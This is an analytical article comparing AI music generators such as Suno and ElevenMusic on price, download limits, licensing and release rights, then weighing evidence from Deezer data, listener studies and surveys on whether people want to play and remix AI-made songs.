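For **a hobbyist who wants a song**, the best choice depends mainly on whether the song will be shared as a link or needed as a file. Suno is better for a birthday song that friends will play from a link, because its v6-mini is free, scores well with listeners and allows unlimited sharing. ElevenMusic is better if the song has to be a file, such as for a home video or slideshow. Gemini is a reasonable alternative for someone who already has the app and doesn't want another account. Given these options, there is little reason to start with Udio.

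A hobbyist who can't decide could enter the same description into Suno and ElevenMusic for free and compare the results. This is a better guide to which one suits the song they want than a ranking based on other people's prompts.

**An artist who wants to release a song** needs a paid plan on either Suno or ElevenMusic. Suno Pro allows 20 downloads a month, which cost about 50 cents each if the artist uses them all, compared with 2.5 cents each on ElevenMusic Pro. Twenty is enough for a single or an album, since a song and its stems count as one download. The limit is a problem for people who export many drafts to work on in other software. They can pay for Suno Premier and use Suno Studio, or choose ElevenMusic.

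Suno grants commercial rights when a paying user downloads a song, while ElevenMusic grants them when the user creates it. Read literally, Suno's rule includes songs made earlier on a free account, a case that ElevenLabs leaves unclear. But an artist who cancels Suno before downloading a song loses the chance to release it.

ElevenMusic has the simpler legal history, which may matter if a distributor or client asks how the developer trained the model. That advantage is smaller now that Believe has agreed to distribute songs made with Suno's licensed model. Someone who cares most about the sound of the first result may still prefer Suno. Release rights matter much less to the many artists who will use a generator only for demos. Axios describes the singer-songwriter Ali Gatie turning rough ideas into demos on Suno and then finishing the songs with producers.

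**A fan who wants to rework known music** will mostly have to wait. ElevenMusic's remix button works on songs from its own users. Suno plans to sell fan remixes, which could give major artists a reason to join, according to The Rundown AI's *Suno launches v6 with music partners and plans paid fan remixes* (2026). Gatie already lets fans there rework his songs. Deezer's remix tool, which doesn't use AI, is another option where the artist has agreed.

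Which service a fan should watch depends on the artist's record company. Universal's artists could appear on Udio's new service or on the platform that ElevenLabs is building with Universal, while Warner's artists could appear on Suno or Udio. Sony hasn't settled with Suno or Udio, so its artists are unlikely to appear on either soon. Artists will generally have to opt in as well, so a record company's deal won't guarantee that a particular song is available.

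### Can ElevenLabs catch up?

In August 2025, licensing was ElevenLabs' clearest advantage, but it has since shrunk more than the company's other advantages. Suno now has licensing deals with Warner, BMG and Believe, and Udio has deals with Universal and Warner. ElevenLabs' only deal with a major label covers a separate platform, so ElevenMusic has fewer famous songs to offer than either rival has arranged to use.

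ElevenLabs still has fewer legal problems, but the value of that advantage depends partly on the Boston court. If the judge decides that Suno's training was fair use, ElevenLabs will have paid for permission that the law didn't require, though it will have kept the goodwill of the people who gave it. If Suno is ordered to pay a large award, the amount ElevenLabs paid will look small by comparison. Someone making a birthday song is unlikely to care, but advertisers and other business customers may not want to wait until 2027 to find out.

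Suno's and Udio's new restrictions have given ElevenMusic another advantage. ElevenLabs raised ElevenMusic's download limits eight days after Suno's caps took effect. It hasn't said it was responding to Suno, but the timing is consistent with an attempt to attract Suno's heaviest users.

This advantage may not last. Record companies have pressed for limits on downloads because they don't want AI songs competing with their own on Spotify. ElevenLabs already keeps remixes inside the app, and if it wanted major-label music in ElevenMusic, it might have to accept tighter limits on downloading other songs.

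Listeners so far haven't preferred ElevenLabs' songs, though the company's experience with synthetic voices should help with singing. In the ranking with vocals, v2.5 is behind two models each from Suno, Mureka and Google. Voice technology may be more useful for the vocal features planned for the Universal platform than for making ordinary songs.

ElevenLabs is also worth more than Suno ($22 billion in September against $5.4 billion in June) and can afford to run a music service at a loss for some time. But it has to divide its money among voices, dubbing, customer-service software and music, whereas Suno spends everything on music and already earns $300 million a year from it. To match that through subscriptions alone, ElevenMusic would need about 2.5 million people paying $9.99 a month.

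ElevenMusic pays creators for plays, while Suno and Udio don't appear to offer ordinary users anything similar. This is a weak reason to switch, because an artist needs 11,000 streams to qualify and most potential listeners are on Suno. In early November, Suno had about 390,000 ratings on the US App Store and 2.6 million reviews on Google Play, according to *Suno Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives*, a page on the software comparison site Tools.us.org. ElevenMusic doesn't have an Android app.

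A larger community also gives people more songs to remix and more listeners for the results, which attracts more users. ElevenLabs can't buy a community as easily as it can buy licences or computing power. Its best chance is probably with people Suno serves less well, such as those who want to keep many files or who need music from a company that the major labels aren't suing. A fan service with Universal's artists could reach a much wider audience, but only if it opens before Udio and Suno have similar services running. Even then, ElevenLabs would be building that audience outside ElevenMusic.

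## Judging whether people want AI music to play and remix

In its April relaunch announcement, ElevenLabs said that its approach "turns passive listeners into active participants". The company was assuming that people would want to play AI songs by artists they have mostly never heard of, and then want to change them.

Record companies and investors expect fans to pay to take part in music. Sceptics think people enjoy making songs for themselves but seldom play a stranger's. ElevenLabs could sell subscriptions either way, but artists who publish on ElevenMusic need the sceptics to be wrong, because their royalties depend on other people playing their songs.

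### What would show demand

| Measure | What it would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of the app | How many people are curious enough to try it | Publicity attracts people who open the app once |
| Returning users, such as the share still active after 30 days | Whether interest lasts | People may come back only to make their own songs |
| Share of listeners who remix | Whether listeners want to take part | Some people press the button once to see what it does |
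| Plays per published song | Whether people play strangers' songs | A few hits raise the average, and artists play their own songs |

The median number of plays per song is more useful than the average. Suppose a service has 1,000 songs, and one gets 50,000 plays while the rest get five each. The average is about 55 plays, but the median is five, and all five may come from the song's maker.

ElevenLabs doesn't appear to have published any of these four numbers for ElevenMusic.

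### What is known about ElevenMusic's users

AppGoblin, a small app tracker, estimated in early June 2026 that the iOS app had 1,600 installs and 469 monthly active users. It estimated revenue at less than $10,000 a month. The app had 31 ratings, averaging 4.33 stars.

The install estimate is hard to reconcile with the 4,000 artists that ElevenLabs counted on the service in April. Either most of them used the website, which AppGoblin doesn't cover, or the estimate is too low. The $10,000 revenue limit isn't informative either, because it equals about 1,000 monthly subscriptions, more than twice the estimated number of active users.

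Other early signs also point to a small audience. In June, ElevenLabs' Czech App Store page showed no average score because the app had too few ratings there. Suno had 158,000 ratings in May, according to Apple's App Store page *Suno*, though its app is older. The ElevenMusic relaunch got 99 upvotes on Product Hunt and came 18th that day, according to hunted.space, which tracks Product Hunt launches. The Product Hunt result is the weakest of these signs because people who vote on new tech products aren't a good sample of music fans.

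A big launch wouldn't have proved much anyway. Appfigures' *Four Months In, How's ElevenLabs' AI Voice Changer Doing?* (2025) estimated that an earlier ElevenLabs app, for synthetic voices, had 54,000 downloads on its first day. Within days, downloads settled at a much lower level.

By October, ElevenMusic users were creating more than a million songs a month, according to Roques, who doesn't give a source for the figure. AppGoblin's 469 users would each have had to make more than 2,100 songs a month to reach that, so the service must have grown a lot, had many more users on the web, or both. A million songs a month could come from 100,000 users averaging 10 songs each, or from 10,000 averaging 100. The figure shows that people use ElevenMusic to make music, which both optimists and sceptics would expect.

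### Why 14 million songs aren't 14 million listens

ElevenLabs' March 2026 count of more than 14 million tracks has the same limitation. The company hadn't released the app yet, so none of those tracks came from it. Companies in gaming, advertising and media were already using the model for custom music, according to Music Business Worldwide.

ElevenLabs hasn't explained how it counts tracks, but the total probably includes drafts. If someone generates 12 versions of the dog song and keeps one, that may add 12 tracks that nobody else hears. But a single track in an advert might reach a million viewers, none of whom chose to play it. The number of tracks created therefore doesn't show how much people listen to them.

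ElevenLabs' total isn't especially large for this industry, either. It averages about 62,000 tracks a day over the seven and a half months since the model came out. Suno users were making some 7 million a day in late 2025, according to MBI Deep Dives' *Music's AI Mess*, which cites a Billboard report on Suno's investor presentation. At that rate, they would have matched ElevenLabs' total in two days.

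Outside researchers can't easily tell whether people want to play and remix AI music. *Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music* (2025), the first systematic study of what Suno and Udio users make, covers only songs that users published. ElevenLabs could settle the question by releasing the share of songs that anyone other than the maker has played.

### Uploads and plays on Deezer

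Deezer publishes figures for both uploads and plays of the AI music it detects. The latest are in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), and earlier ones are in Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* and *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*. All the figures are for songs made entirely by AI.

| Date | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Share of plays | Fraudulent share of those plays |
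|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | More than 50,000 | 34% | About 0.5% | Up to 70% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 1–3% | Up to 85% in 2025 |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | More than 50% on peak days | 1–3% | Up to 85% in 2025 |

Across Deezer's whole catalogue, only 8% of plays in 2025 were fraudulent. If the 85% figure still holds, genuine plays of AI songs make up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all plays on Deezer. The true share could be higher, because 85% is an upper limit.

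This favours the sceptics, since people upload far more AI music than anyone wants to hear, but the gap between uploads and plays exaggerates the lack of interest. New songs compete with decades of hits, so half of one day's uploads would never get half of the plays, whoever made them. Deezer also keeps AI songs out of its recommendations, and many uploaders plan to fake plays with bots, so they aren't trying to please listeners. A fairer test would compare AI songs with human songs by equally unknown artists released in the same month. Deezer sells its detection software, so it benefits when other companies worry about AI music.

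The trend is also hard to interpret. Daily uploads of AI songs rose by half between January and October while their share of plays stayed at 1–3%, but the share could have doubled within that range. Belfiore (2026) reports in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* that in July, when AI songs first passed half of daily uploads, Deezer announced plans to delete tracks linked to fraud or unplayed for months.

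Another Deezer figure is more favorable to AI music. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other streaming services in October, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. Yet 74% of the streaming users in the survey thought they had none. These are different groups of people, and a single track was enough to count toward the 57%, but AI songs clearly do get into ordinary people's collections. Many of those people probably didn't know they were saving AI songs, whereas every song on ElevenMusic uses AI.

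### Can people hear the difference?

In November 2025, the polling company Ipsos played two AI songs and one human song to 9,000 people in eight countries for Deezer, and 97% couldn't tell which were which. If a correct answer meant identifying all three songs, the 3% success rate is worse than flipping a coin for each song, which would succeed 12.5% of the time. People may assume that most songs are human. Someone who randomly called each song human 80% of the time would get all three right about 3% of the time. A "don't know" option could also have lowered the score.

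Musical training may not help people much in telling AI music from human music. Chang and Jing (2026), in *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, asked 71 musically trained people to judge the origin of 18 melodic excerpts made by humans, AI or both. The link between their answers and the truth was statistically significant but very small. Assuming everyone judged every excerpt, its strength was about 0.1 on a scale from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link). The excerpts were melodies rather than full songs, so the listeners had no singer's voice to go by.

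In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) asked participants to tell which song in a pair was human and which was from Suno. They used songs made by Suno users, and a randomised crossover design to test whether similarity between the paired songs affected the answers. Listeners were more reliable when the two songs were alike, and they mostly mentioned the vocals and technical details. Ordinary listeners have no matching human song for comparison, so they are likely to miss more AI songs.

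These results favour the optimists' view that the sound of AI music needn't put people off, but they don't show that anyone would choose to listen to it.

### Does an AI label make people like a song less?

*Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) tested this with 76 AI-generated songs and 178 participants in three groups, changing only the label. One group believed the songs were AI-generated, one believed they were soundtracks, and one had no information about them.

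| Label | Average liking |
|---|---|
| AI-generated | 2.87 |
| None | 2.89 |
| Soundtrack | 3.15 |

The AI label made no detectable difference compared with no label. The soundtrack label raised liking by about 0.4 standard deviations compared with the AI label, a modest effect, and none of the labels changed how intense people found the emotions in the music. These results are fairly good news for ElevenMusic, whose users know that the songs involve AI. They also suggest that a believable human story behind a song makes people like it more.

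*Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), a smaller experiment, found a larger effect. It compared people who saw correct "AI" and "human" labels with people who saw the labels swapped. For calm music, 41% of the first group preferred the AI track, compared with 72% of the second group, who thought a human had composed it. For upbeat music, the figures were 37% and 50%. Overall, the odds of preferring AI music were three times as high with swapped labels, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 7.4, so the true effect could be slight or very large.

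Of the 34 people who preferred the calm AI track, 32 thought a human had made it. They may have thought so because they liked it, so the result doesn't show that people like AI music only when they are fooled. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a study of pictures and poems, found that people who like an AI work tend to decide that a human made it. It also cites a music experiment in which listeners' liking for human-composed excerpts predicted whether they thought a human had composed them.

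Listeners' reactions to AI music also depend on genre. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, a review of this research, describes an experiment in which listeners liked human-sounding classical excerpts less when told that AI had composed them. In electronic music, the AI label didn't consistently reduce liking. So listeners might object less to the drum and bass remix of the folk song than to the original.

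In the second of two studies in *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, participants imagined fewer and less engaging stories when they believed that AI had composed the music, whether or not it had. This supports the sceptics' case, particularly for a service that wants fans to feel close to artists.

### What people tell pollsters

Ipsos repeated its survey for Deezer in 2026, again with 9,000 people in eight countries, of whom 6,672 used music streaming. Of those users, 61% said they would listen to fully AI-generated music at least once out of curiosity, down five points from 2025, and 41% said they would like to filter it out, down from 45%. Willingness to try a song once is weak evidence that people would play such songs every week, so these answers slightly favour the sceptics.

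Attitudes depend on how the artist uses AI. Some 54% of respondents would find it unacceptable for a favourite artist to use AI to create a full track with little human involvement, while 45% would accept AI in producing, mixing or mastering. These results are more favourable to *Eleven Album Vol. 2*, which has human singers, than to songs generated from keywords.

Attitudes also vary by country. In Brazil, 61% agreed that AI could be a valuable tool for making music, compared with 35% across all eight countries. The US figure was 37%, down 17 points in a year. Brazil looks like a more promising market than the United States, and ElevenMusic is available in Portuguese.

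The research firm Luminate also found that net interest in AI music fell from −13% in May 2025 to −20% in November, with the largest drops among the youngest listeners, according to the blog post *Suno's $5B Bet That Nobody Wants to Talk About*. A negative number presumably means that more people are uninterested than interested. About a third were indifferent, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). Indifferent listeners may not mind AI music in a background playlist, but they are unlikely to remix it.

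There doesn't appear to be a large public survey on whether people want to remix songs. The share of listeners who press Remix would be better evidence than a survey, because people often say they would use a feature and then don't.

### Will fans pay to take part?

Record companies expect people to want AI music they can play and remix. Warner's Kyncl told staff that money from creating music, rather than listening to it, "will only grow" as more services let fans remix, according to Axios. When Universal signed its deal, ElevenLabs (2026) quoted Universal's chairman, Lucian Grainge, as saying that AI can "deepen engagement between artists and fans". Angelo describes such deals as partly a bet that letting fans play with the technology will make it less mysterious. If it does, the hostility in the surveys could fade.

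Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Suno, thinks most people want to do more than consume. Its *Doubling Down on Suno, the Platform for Creative Entertainment* (2026) challenges an old rule of thumb that 1% of an online platform's users create, 9% engage and 90% only consume. Menlo reports that the average Suno session lasts 55 minutes, compared with about 30 on Spotify. C.C. Gong, a Menlo investor, has moved most of her own listening from Spotify to Suno, according to The Decoder.

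Suno's 2 million subscribers show that people will pay to make songs. But the session figure doesn't separate making songs from playing them, or a user's own songs from other people's. Menlo describes making something as the purpose in itself, which is close to the sceptics' view.

Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, has made similar comments. TBPN Digest (2026), summarising an interview, reports that Suno users love their own music as much as other people's, and that plays are spread more evenly than on Spotify, where a few stars dominate. A more even spread could mean that many unknown artists find an audience, or that millions of people are playing their own songs. Shulman also told Sequoia Capital, in *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, that the team had "so much fun" with an early version even though the music was terrible. This supports the sceptical view, because it shows that people can enjoy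 making songs that others wouldn't want to hear.

Some AI songs are popular. Menlo mentions one made with Suno, known as the "Puerto Rico" song, which people were calling the song of the summer in May. Strangers will evidently play an AI song if it's catchy enough, but we can't tell from a single hit whether they want to hear the millions of other songs made that week.

It's less clear how long the interest lasts. MBI Deep Dives puts Suno's 30-day retention rate at 25% and concludes that many people experiment and then leave. That rate is good if it covers everyone who tried the service, since most free apps keep far fewer, but poor if it covers only paying subscribers.

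Kyncl's prediction is about fans remixing "music they know and love", but ElevenMusic mostly offers songs its users don't know yet. A fan who would pay to put a favourite singer's hit over a disco beat may not want to do the same to a stranger's song, so even a successful launch of the Universal platform wouldn't show that people want to remix the songs on ElevenMusic.
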